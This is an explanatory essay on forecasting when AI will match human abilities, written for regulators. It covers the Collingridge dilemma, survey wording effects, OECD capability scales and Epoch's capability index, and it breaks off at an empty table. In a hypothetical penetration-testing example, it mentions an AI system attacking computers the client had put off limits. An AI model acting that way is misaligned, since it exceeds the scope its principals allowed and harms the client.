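# Forecasting which human cognitive abilities AI will match, and when, as a basis for regulation

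## Why regulators need forecasts of AI ability

Forecasts of AI ability are estimates of what AI systems will be able to do by some future date, usually compared with what people can do. Regulators need them because laws can take years to come into force. The European Union's AI Act, for example, took more than three years to get from proposal to entry into force. An official who in 2026 drafts a rule that binds companies from 2028 is writing for systems that nobody has built yet, and has to guess what those systems will do well, what they will still do badly, and which of their abilities could hurt people.

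The AI systems that a rule covers can gain major new abilities within three years. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that leading AI systems now pass licensing exams in law and medicine, write working software from simple prompts, and answer doctoral-level science questions as well as specialists do. No system could reliably do any of these things when ChatGPT launched three years earlier. Even descriptions of current abilities go out of date quickly. The first edition of the series, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), came out in January 2025 and needed two updates before the year ended.

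### The Collingridge dilemma

In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in England, described the problem of controlling new technologies. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains his two conditions for avoiding a technology's harm. Somebody must know that the harm exists or is coming, and it must still be possible to change the technology. These conditions seldom hold at the same time. A young technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to justify changing it, and by the time the effects are clear, change is slow and expensive.

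Collingridge wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," a sentence Evgeny Morozov chose for Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012). Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed the design and use of cars, but it could not have foreseen air pollution or the problems with lead in petrol. Decades later the damage was obvious, but by then the car was very hard to change.

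Changing a technology late is hard because technologies come to depend on one another, so altering one means altering many. AI may reach that stage quickly. Bengio and colleagues put the number of weekly users of leading systems at 700 million or more. Some developers also end the period of easy change in a day by publishing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download and run it. Nobody can recall such a model afterwards, and its users can remove its safeguards more easily than those of a model that stays on the developer's own computers.

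Collingridge thought early prediction was hopeless, so he did not conclude that governments should forecast better. He held that people make decisions about a new technology in ignorance, without usable probabilities. He advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, where mistakes can be detected quickly and undone with little loss. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) describes the rest of his advice, which later writers often leave out when they cite the dilemma: keeping several technical options open, choosing designs that tolerate error, and favouring many small units over a few large and costly ones.

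Croy pointed out that staying ready to correct mistakes also requires prediction. It costs money, and how much to spend depends on how frequent and severe the mistakes will be. A government in 1908 that wanted to stay ready to correct problems caused by the car would have had to pay for monitoring air pollution, when nobody had the foresight or the instruments to do it. If the mistakes turn out to be rare or trivial, the money is wasted. Croy thought that with most technologies, we are somewhere between complete ignorance of their effects and knowledge that arrives too late. The effects of the electric car in 1990, for example, were much easier to foresee than those of the petrol car in 1908. How far anyone can trust a prediction about a given technology is therefore a matter for research.

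Croy's objection is fairly strong in the case of AI. A regulator who wants flexible rules still has to decide which abilities to monitor, how often, and how much to spend on monitoring. Those decisions require at least a rough idea of how AI's abilities will develop.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call AI's version of this problem the evidence dilemma. The abilities of AI systems change fast, but evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful. If they wait for conclusive data, they leave people exposed in the meantime. Collingridge worried mainly that the technology would become hard to change, and the evidence dilemma adds the risk that bad rules will too.

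The dilemma of whether to act early on weak evidence is more acute for some risks than for others. There is now solid real-world evidence of harms from AI-generated media and from weaknesses in computer security. For risks that would come only with more capable systems, researchers have to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theoretical argument. Biological weapons fall somewhere in between. In 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because they could no longer rule out, from their tests, that the models would give a novice meaningful help in making such a weapon. It is also unclear how much the difficulty of obtaining materials still holds novices back. The developers chose to act early despite the weak evidence. A regulator looking at the same results would have faced the same choice, but without the developers' freedom to change course at the next release.

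Bengio and colleagues set out the dilemma but do not recommend how to resolve it. Their stated role is to synthesise scientific evidence so that policymakers can make better-informed decisions. The advisory panel, whose members come from more than 30 countries and international organisations, gave only technical comments and endorses no policy. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make a good argument for separating the assessment of evidence from the choice of policy. A forecast can inform that choice but not settle it, because people who accept the same forecast may still want different things, have different powers and budgets, and bear different risks.

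### Ability, use and harm

Most forecasts concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. To compare these models with each other and with people, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One well-known benchmark, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), covers expert-level knowledge in 57 subjects. Sarma and colleagues report that when MMLU appeared in 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43 percent, against roughly 90 percent for human experts. By 2023 GPT-4 had reached 86.4 percent, and many frontier models have since scored in the high 80s. MMLU is now saturated, meaning that the best systems score so close to the maximum that any further progress no longer shows.

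Extrapolation means extending a measured trend beyond the last measurement. For example, the computing power that developers use to train frontier models has grown about four- to sixfold a year since 2010. If that growth continued through the two years before the official's rule takes effect, the largest training runs of 2028 would use 16 to 36 times as much computing power as those of 2026. Forecasting what the resulting models could do also requires an argument about how computing power relates to ability, and much of the disagreement among forecasters is about that relationship.

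Forecasters also predict different things, which people often confuse. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three events: a system with some ability first exists, perhaps only inside the company that made it; products and workplaces use it widely; and it measurably affects jobs, productivity or security. The delays between these events can be very long. American factories took up electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. Some adoption is faster. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, although signing up for a service is a much smaller step than rebuilding a business around it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means, roughly, systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Because of these delays, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may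 both be right.

This distinction determines when a regulator needs to have a rule ready. A model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone sells it. Help for displaced workers can wait for signs of displacement, but the legislation and programmes behind it take years to set up, so work on them has to start sooner. Ability alone does not determine harm, because whether a new capability gives attackers an advantage also depends on the practical obstacles they face. Bengio and colleagues also warn of an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world.

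### The main families of forecasting method

The review by Sarma and colleagues is a convenient overview of the methods, with two cautions. It is not a systematic review, because most of this literature is on blogs, forecasting platforms and research groups' websites. Also, language models wrote most of its first draft, which the human researchers then checked and revised.

Trend extrapolation is the most direct method. Research organisations such as Epoch AI and METR, which track AI progress, record benchmark scores, computing power, or the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, and project the trend forward. The method starts from things anyone can observe, but it assumes continuity, so it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. Any flaw in the measure also affects the forecast. When developers aim at a particular benchmark, scores on it can rise faster than the ability it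 was meant to represent.

A second family of forecasts models the inputs to AI development, above all computing power. The best-known example, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 study *Biological Anchors*, estimated how much computation it might take to match the human brain and when developers could afford that much. Her median was around 2050, and later analysts who put newer data into the model got central estimates around 2030. Building such a model requires stating every assumption, which is an advantage over intuition. But estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, and a modest change in them can move the forecast by decades. Sarma and colleagues add that nobody has systematically replicated the most influential of these models.

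Expert judgement includes surveys of AI researchers and platforms such as Metaculus, which combine the predictions of many forecasters. People can consider factors that no model includes, but their answers also depend on how a question is worded. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while their median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Nobody has a record of accuracy on AGI, because it has not happened yet.

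Scenarios describe several ways events could plausibly unfold, rather than giving a single date, so that planners can check whether anyone would be ready for them. Bengio and colleagues include four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), ranging from stagnation to accelerating progress. Sarma and colleagues think all forecasts should serve policy in roughly this way. They point out that defence planners prepare for an attack without first agreeing on its probability. The danger is that planners will settle on the scenarios they find comfortable.

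Forecasts from surveys, forecasting platforms and models of inputs have all moved towards earlier dates in recent years. Sarma and colleagues treat that shift as a strong signal and any specific year as a weak one. Even the shift may deserve somewhat less weight, since they note that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors.

Forecast dates for major AI milestones can be two decades apart. Sarma and colleagues report that AI agents could manage week-long projects by late 2026 or early 2027 if the faster recent trend holds, which might allow them to start automating AI research. In the 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. The gap is partly due to the different milestones, but people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the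 same data also reach very different conclusions. An official who trusts the early date may conclude that a rule binding from 2028 comes too late, while one who trusts the late date may think it would burden companies for nearly two decades before it serves its main purpose.

### From a forecast to a rule

Suppose a regulator wants to impose duties on the developers of any AI system that can break into computer networks as well as a skilled professional. Using a forecast to support that rule takes several steps, and an error in any of them carries through to the end.

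1. Define the ability and the people to be matched. "A skilled professional" might mean a typical practitioner or one of the best in the world, and AI systems could reach the two levels years apart.
2. Measure AI systems and people on the same tasks. Sarma and colleagues caution that the human side of such comparisons often lacks rigour.
3. Extend the measured trend to 2028, and state a range.
4. Allow for uneven progress. A system may write excellent code and still fail to recover from a basic error halfway through a long job.
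5. Check the test results against real work and real harm. In one competition an AI agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software, yet Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more from such help.
6. Ask what could bend the trend, such as a shortage of data or energy on one side and AI systems that speed up AI research on the other, and compare the result with what other forecasters expect.
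7. Choose a policy that does tolerably well across the range of dates that remains.
8. Write the rule so that it can adjust. One way is a trigger, a measurable condition, fixed in advance, that brings a duty into force when a system meets it. Sarma and colleagues want triggers for reassessing plans but are wary of automatic ones. AI systems have already passed professional exams and exhausted benchmarks meant to last for years, they observe, and no single milestone of that kind changed policy dramatically.

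## What it means for an AI system to match a human ability

Forecasters often predict that AI will reach "human level" by some year. Such a prediction can't be checked, because people's abilities differ enormously and the phrase doesn't specify which people to compare with the AI, or how. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a review of the field's vocabulary, argues that definitions can also affect policy agendas and how well governments can enforce their rules.

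Forecasting when AI will reach "human level" requires specifying which people it must match, on which tasks, how reliably, at what cost and speed, and with what tools and supervision.

### The five choices

An AI system could be compared with average adults, working professionals or the best experts alive. For specialist skills, the average adult is a very low bar. Most adults cannot break into a computer network, so by that standard an old program that tries known passwords would already count as human-level.

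Forecasts often use the same label for different sets of tasks. Since 2016 AI researchers have answered surveys about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, the H stands for "human", and machines need to do only 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses HLMI for AI that beats people at every cognitive task, which leaves out physical work. Predicted dates for HLMI may therefore not be comparable. A set of tasks can also be too demanding in some ways and too lenient in others. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours criticises a definition used on Metaculus for this reason. The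 definition includes robotics, where AI lags, but no long projects, so a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

Reliability matters because a system that succeeds half the time can help a programmer who checks every result, but it can't be left in charge of a hospital's records. METR therefore reports a model's time horizon at a stated success rate. The 80 percent time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes with 80 percent probability. In May 2026, METR put this horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The model's 99 percent horizon would have been much shorter.

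Matching a human score may have little practical importance if the AI system costs far more than a person. In late 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 model passed the nominal human score on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that involve working out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report in *ARC-AGI-2* that it solved 76 percent of the puzzles at an estimated $200 each, and 88 percent at $20,000 each. They paid the people who tested the harder second version $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each puzzle solved, or roughly $10 to $15 per correct answer. The model's cost per puzzle was more than ten times the human payment per correct answer in its cheaper setting, and more than a thousand times in its more expensive one.

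Forecasters can also change how fast an AI must work to count as matching a human. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* defined its milestone for automated programming as an AI that works 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer. The same forecasters later switched to a milestone that requires less efficiency.

The last choice, which tools and supervision to allow, applies to both the AI system and the professional it is compared with. The AI system may work alone, or with a person who sets up the task, corrects it halfway and picks the best of several attempts. The professional may have a search engine, specialist software, or another AI system. As AI tools spread through a profession, "as good as a human who uses AI" becomes a changing standard, very different from the fixed standard of "as good as a human without AI".

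### Two human levels on one test

ARC-AGI-2, the successor to the puzzle test that o3 took, shows how much a human baseline depends on who is tested. The first version had no consistent human baseline for its hidden tasks, so Chollet and colleagues tested 407 people from many occupations in person between November 2024 and May 2025. Of the participants' 13,405 attempts at candidate puzzles, 62 percent succeeded. Epoch AI's *ARC-AGI-2* gives the average human score as 60 percent.

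ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI-2 test, kept a puzzle only if at least two people had each solved it in two attempts or fewer. Its *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* says that about nine or ten people tried each puzzle. By that standard, the human level is 100 percent, because people can solve every puzzle on the test. An AI system that scored 80 percent would be well above the average test-taker but would still fail a fifth of the puzzles, all of which some members of the public had solved.

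Both figures are legitimate, but 60 percent is roughly what to expect from one person, while 100 percent is the result for a group in which possibly no single member could have solved every puzzle. The selection rule also lets some very hard puzzles through. If only one person in ten can solve a puzzle and ten people try it, the chance that at least two succeed is about 26 percent. A forecaster who calls such a puzzle "easy for humans" is basing that judgment on the two luckiest or most able people out of ten.

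The average also has a weakness, because it depends on who took the test. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* points out that the test-takers were not a representative sample. Scores also differed between groups on ARC-AGI-1, where two people who tried the hidden puzzles scored 97 and 98 percent, while 1,729 online workers averaged 64 percent on a public set.

ARC Prize has since changed the human baseline for ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games that scores players on how few actions they need. It first compared AI systems with the second-best human player on each level, then switched to the median player so that one unusually efficient run no longer sets the standard, as it explains in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. A change like that can raise an AI system's score without any change to the system.

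### From "all tasks" to "all occupations"

The best-known case of wording changing a forecast comes from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which two questions that sound almost the same produced dates almost 70 years apart. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The survey asked 1,714 of them when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers," and the resulting forecast was 2047. It asked 774 when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that for any occupation, somebody could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than people, and the forecast was 2116. Both groups were told to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

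Each respondent gave three points, each pairing a year with a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50 percent. Neither of the two dates is the middle respondent's answer, although both are often called medians.

A gap of 69 years is surprising because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly so. Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap, but they suggest several explanations. Only the question about tasks began by assuming that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering about all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers in turn, and name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific jobs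 may have made full automation seem further off. Some respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks," or answered about adoption despite the instruction not to.

Even within the question about tasks, the format changed the answers a lot. Half of the respondents named the year by which they saw a 50 percent chance, and their combined answer was 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, such as 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, which put the 50 percent point 34 years away. The published date of 2047 averages the two formats with equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate.

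These dates are outdated, because researchers gave them in the autumn of 2023, before most of the AI systems in use today existed. But the wording of the question has affected the answers in all four rounds. In the 2016 round, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the date for full automation of labour was 122 years away, about 77 years later than the date for all tasks. The gap was 104 years in 2022. In the latest round, which researchers answered in December 2024, it was 56 years, with 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report. Because the gap appeared in four rounds with different respondents, it is unlikely to be a fluke. A regulator who quotes either date without the question behind it leaves out a difference of about half a century between the two forecasts.

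### The OECD's nine scales

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, released in a trial version in June 2025, rate AI separately on nine human abilities instead of using a single human level. The abilities are language; creativity; problem solving; social interaction; metacognition and critical thinking; knowledge, learning and memory; vision; handling objects; and robotic intelligence. Metacognition means monitoring one's own thinking, including knowing what one does not know.

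Economists who study automation usually break jobs down into tasks. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* explains why the organisation chose human abilities instead. A modern economy contains thousands or tens of thousands of tasks, and most draw on several abilities that AI may acquire at different times. A short list of abilities is easier for officials to follow. Human abilities also change slowly, so a scale built on them should outlast benchmarks that AI systems saturate within a few years.

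Each scale has five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, such as retrieving web pages, and level 5 means reproducing every aspect of the human ability. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and testing experts designed the scales in a five-year project, and 25 outside researchers reviewed them in late 2024. The experts used formal tests where these existed, along with competitions and studies of individual systems. For abilities such as creativity and social interaction, where good tests are scarce, they relied on their own judgement.

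According to the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*, a system must show most aspects of a level "consistently and reliably" to reach it. In November 2024, the experts applied this rule to language models on the language scale. The models had most of what level 3 requires, but they reasoned poorly, made up facts and could not learn as they went along. The experts placed them on the border between levels 2 and 3 and then gave them level 3. Elsewhere the OECD describes a level as covering *all* aspects of the ability up to that point. Read strictly, that definition would have put the same models at level 2.

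The scales are useful for describing AI to people who do not follow benchmarks, and they require reliability, which most definitions of human-level AI do not. They are much less suited to deciding when a legal duty begins. The OECD concedes that some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts, so it has not settled even the first of the five choices. Each rating also describes the best AI of any kind for that ability, so no single system need have the whole profile. On creativity, the level 3 example was AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, while typical language models were at level 2. The steps between levels also differ in size, so a forecaster cannot use a rise from level 2 to level 3 to project when AI will reach level 4.

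The OECD suggests level 5 on all nine scales as a possible benchmark for AGI. This is far more demanding than the definitions most forecasters use, because the scales include manipulation and robotics.

### Three definitions forecasters use

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). Its definition of AGI is limited to mainly non-physical occupations and requires the system to be for sale. Respondents estimate when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, so they have to predict both what AI will do and how the other panelists will judge it.

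The AI Futures Project considers the term AGI too vague and has largely replaced it with narrower milestones. A superhuman AI researcher can do all the work of AI research and development, including what researchers call taste, which means choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. Top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The footnotes to the project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) give the conditions that make these two definitions testable. The table compares all three definitions on the five choices.

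| Choice | AGI | Superhuman AI researcher | Top-expert-dominating AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Professionals at the 90th percentile, as they performed in 2025 | A staff as skilled as the top researcher | The best human experts |
| Tasks | 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | AI research and development | Virtually all cognitive tasks, tested as 95% of remote jobs in the United States |
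| Reliability | No success rate | No success rate | No success rate, but must "fully automate" the jobs |
| Cost and speed | At most five times the cost of human labour | 1% of the company's computing power, plus up to 5% to automate coding | Any tenth of the jobs, using half of US computing power for AI |
| Tools and supervision | Not stated | No human researchers needed | A large technology company's resources and three months to prepare |

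None of the three specifies a success rate. This matters less than it seems for the AI Futures Project's milestones, since a system that replaces a whole staff has to be dependable enough to get the work done. But people could disagree about whether a system counts as AGI, because it might outperform a very good accountant on average and still make an occasional error that no accountant would make.

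Short versions of a definition tend to differ from the full one. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's article describes AGI as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, a much higher standard than the 90th percentile in the full definition. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes top-expert-dominating AI as able to automate all white-collar work, while the earlier test required 95 percent of remote jobs. It also says that AI reaches the level of a superhuman AI researcher at roughly the point where a company would rather fire all its human researchers than keep a team of the world's best without AI.

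Differences in definition explain only some of the disagreement about dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects AGI in 2050, if it comes this century, while Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 percent chance that top-expert-dominating AI arrives before 2028. Yet their milestone sets a higher standard of skill, the best experts rather than the 90th percentile. Their definition is less strict about cost and does not require a product on sale, but those differences could hardly account for two decades. Most of the gap must come from different beliefs about how fast AI is improving.

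### One forecast, four questions

The official in the earlier example wants to impose duties on developers whose AI can break into computer networks as well as a skilled professional. A forecaster tells her that by the end of 2028 AI will match human security testers, whom organisations pay to attack their systems and report the weaknesses.

To make the claim testable, imagine that a public agency builds 40 practice networks, keeps their designs secret, and hires 30 working testers to attack them. All the numbers here are invented. The forecaster's sentence could then mean any of these:

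1. Will an AI system, with a junior tester correcting it, break into at least as many of the networks as the median professional does alone, in one week per network?
2. Will an AI system on general sale, with no human help, match the median professional's total, counting only networks that it enters in at least four of five attempts, for no more than the professional's fee?
3. Will any AI system, including one its developer has not released, break into a network that only the three best testers could enter, given ten attempts and no limit on cost?
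4. Will an AI system do the whole job, from agreeing with the client what to attack to writing the report, without straying outside the agreed limits, so well that clients who cannot tell who did the work prefer it to the median professional's at least half the time?

Whether an AI system matches a human ability can depend on whether the test requires reliable success or only one success in several attempts. Suppose a system has a 20 percent chance of breaking into a very hard network on each attempt. It falls far short of succeeding in four of five attempts. But if it makes ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. In practice the chance would be lower, because the system may miss the same weakness every time, and failed attempts can alert the defenders. Even so, a system too unreliable for any client to hire could be very useful to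 an attacker who can keep trying.

Help from a junior tester could also hide a serious weakness. A system that often gets stuck on trivial errors until someone points them out might do well with supervision but badly alone. And a system could be excellent at breaking in but fail at the whole job because it attacks computers the client had put off limits.

The right question depends on what the rule is for. To prevent catastrophic attacks, the official needs the question about unreleased systems and the hardest networks, since a single success could do the damage and a determined attacker might pay a great deal for it. If she is licensing commercial security testing, the whole job matters more. She should ask forecasters for a separate probability on each question that bears on her rule. She also needs to specify in advance who will judge the results and what happens if nobody builds the networks.

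## Turning benchmark scores into a trend

Once a forecaster knows exactly what an AI system must do to match a human ability, she can plot scores on a suitable benchmark and extend the line. Doing this with raw percentages gives bad forecasts, because benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve. They barely move while the test is far too hard for the models, climb quickly through the middle, and flatten near the maximum.

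### The S-curve and log-odds

Forecasters straighten the S-curve by converting percentages into log-odds. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a score of 50 percent means odds of 1 and a score of 80 percent means odds of 4. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, or ln(p / (1 − p)) for a score p. They rise by 0.71 when a score goes from 2 to 4 percent, from 50 to 67 percent, or from 96 to 98 percent.

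Suppose the best model's odds of success on a test double every four months, starting from a score of 2 percent. The score is 14 percent after one year, 57 percent after two and 91 percent after three. The log-odds rise by the same amount each year, but someone watching the percentages would see a slow first year, a breakthrough in the second and the start of a slowdown in the third. Extending the first year's gain of 12 points in a straight line would give a forecast of 26 percent for the end of the second year, less than half the actual score.

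Gains near the top of a benchmark's scale are also larger than they look. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's hardest set of mathematics problems. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88 percent on it in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September, OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported 98 percent for the company's new model. In log-odds, that ten-point gain is as large as one from 13 to 50 percent.

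Log-odds are unreliable near the two ends of the scale, though. On a test with 50 questions, going from 48 to 49 correct answers adds 0.71, so one lucky guess can raise the log-odds as much as an improvement from 50 to 67 percent. Real tests also distort the curve, because random guessing earns about 25 percent on questions with four options and faulty questions can keep even a perfect model below 100 percent.

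### How the capability index links tests

Any single benchmark covers only a short stretch of progress. GPT-2 and its much weaker predecessor would both score zero on FrontierMath, while two of OpenAI's later models would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. Tracking progress over many years requires linking easy tests to hard ones.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked out a way to do this, with funding from Google DeepMind, which also employs two of the authors. Epoch AI uses their method for its capability index, a single score per model that it estimates from results on many benchmarks. The index is called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method resembles item response theory, which testing experts use to compare people who answered different questions. Its formula is

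score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the S-curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. The slope, α, depends on how much the benchmark's tasks differ in difficulty. When they are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, and scores rise sharply as models reach that level.

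An invented example shows how the formula compares models that have no test in common. Suppose every slope is 1 and an easy test has a difficulty of 0. An old model scores 73 percent on the easy test, which puts its capability at 1. A middling model scores 88 percent on the easy test, which puts its capability at 2. It also scores 27 percent on a hard test, so the hard test's difficulty must be 3. A new model has taken only the hard test and scores 73 percent, which puts its capability at 4. The old and new models can be compared because the middling model took both tests, and the new model should score about 98 percent on the easy test.

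The comparison depends on the middling model. If that model is unusually weak in the subject of the hard test, the test will look harder than it is and the new model will look better than it is. Ho and colleagues therefore left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They then calculated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they set WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1. The ECI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

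The calculation uses no dates or data on computing power, so it does not build in a straight-line trend over time. The best models' capability still rises in a fairly straight line, which is the main reason to take the index seriously as a basis for forecasts.

A single number still leaves a lot out. On benchmarks with more than 25 results, the formula's predictions explain 71 percent of the variation in scores on average, and the errors are systematic. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests programming, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while some of Google's Gemini models did the reverse. When every model scores close to zero, as happens on the newest benchmarks, it's impossible to tell whether a test is slightly or far too hard, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of such tests.

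The index also depends on which benchmarks go into it, and the 38 lean towards mathematics and reasoning. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding information. MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks* reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record on the ECI. But *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post from the company noze, reports that the model came fourth, behind three Claude models, on a rival index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, which adds many of the company's own tests, is not comparable with the public one, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*.

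### The frontier since 2023

Ho and colleagues estimated from the data they had in late 2025 that frontier models gained 0.55 units a year (95 percent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). That is about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, or roughly 13 points on the ECI. They also convert capability into the length of tasks that a model can complete.

To test a straight line as a forecast, they fitted one to models released before September 2024 and compared its predictions with the following year's results. The predictions were slightly too low. They chose that date as a hard case because OpenAI released the first reasoning models that month. These models work through a problem in many intermediate steps before answering, and every model that raised the frontier over the next year was a reasoning model. One test from one starting date is weak evidence, but the error was small for a year in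 which the technology changed so much.

When Ho and colleagues allowed the trend line to change slope once, the best fit placed the change in April 2024, with growth of 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after. Epoch AI later extended the data back to December 2021 and estimated growth of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 after, although it warns that estimates for models from before 2023 are very uncertain. In September 2026, Epoch AI instead fitted separate lines to the best reasoning and non-reasoning models, and found growth of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others.

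All three analyses show the growth rate roughly doubling, but they use much the same data. The cause of the increase is less certain than its size. A bend in the trend in April 2024 comes five months before the first reasoning model. Developers also changed several things at around the same time, including how they trained models and how much computing power the models used to answer.

The table lists selected models that set the record when they came out. The intervals show how much the estimates vary when Epoch AI resamples the underlying scores.

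| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | Fixed by definition |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | Fixed by definition |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
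| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | – |

The last row, from Epoch AI's page on GPT-6 Astra, is a small test of the trend. The line for reasoning models is based only on record-setting models released up to June 2026. On the day OpenAI launched Astra, the line was at 165.3, with a 90 percent interval of 162.0 to 170.8. Astra scored slightly above the line and well inside the interval.

A regulator might use the index as an early warning that progress has sped up again. Ho and colleagues tested this on simulated data. Under realistic conditions, their method detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also reported a speed-up in 38 percent of simulations that contained none. If a real speed-up happened in one year out of ten, and the method always caught it, fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be correct. An alarm could justify a closer look at the evidence, but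 the method is far too unreliable to trigger a legal duty.

### One year ahead

The line for reasoning models rises by 14 points a year and reaches 170 on 1 January 2027, with a 90 percent interval of 166 to 176. If it continued for another year, it would reach 184 at the start of 2028, and the best model would be as far above GPT-6 Astra as Astra is above GPT-5. If growth instead slowed to the older rate of 6 points a year at the start of 2027, the score in 2028 would be 176. If growth doubled to 28 points a year, the score would be 198. Epoch AI's interval accounts for noisy scores and for models that land above or below the line, but not for a change in the trend.

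An official drafting a rule for 2028 can expect that, even in the slow case, the systems it covers will be clearly better than the best of 2026 at the kinds of task in the index. She can also expect several companies to reach any given level within months of each other. The ten best models in the study by Ho and colleagues were within about 0.2 units of each other, which is four or five months of progress at the frontier. Models with published weights are not far behind. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3 in July 2026, a level that the frontier had passed in March. If she wants safeguards in place before anyone can download a model of a given ability, she has roughly four months after the first such model appears.

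She cannot tell from the projection whether a system at 184 can break into a company's network. One of the 38 benchmarks, Cybench, consists of hacking exercises, and she could use the formula to convert an index of 184 into an expected Cybench score. But a model trained heavily on hacking could score much higher than expected, as Claude models did in programming. She would also need to know how a Cybench score relates to breaking into a defended network. The index also leaves out price and speed, so she could not use it to judge whether attackers could afford to use the system.

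### How long hard benchmarks last

Test designers usually choose tasks that current models fail, so first scores are low. How quickly scores then rise is more informative. The table shows scores on four tests intended to be very hard. Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-level questions from many academic fields.

| Benchmark | Released | Best early score | Later best scores | Position by December 2026 |
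|---|---|---|---|---|
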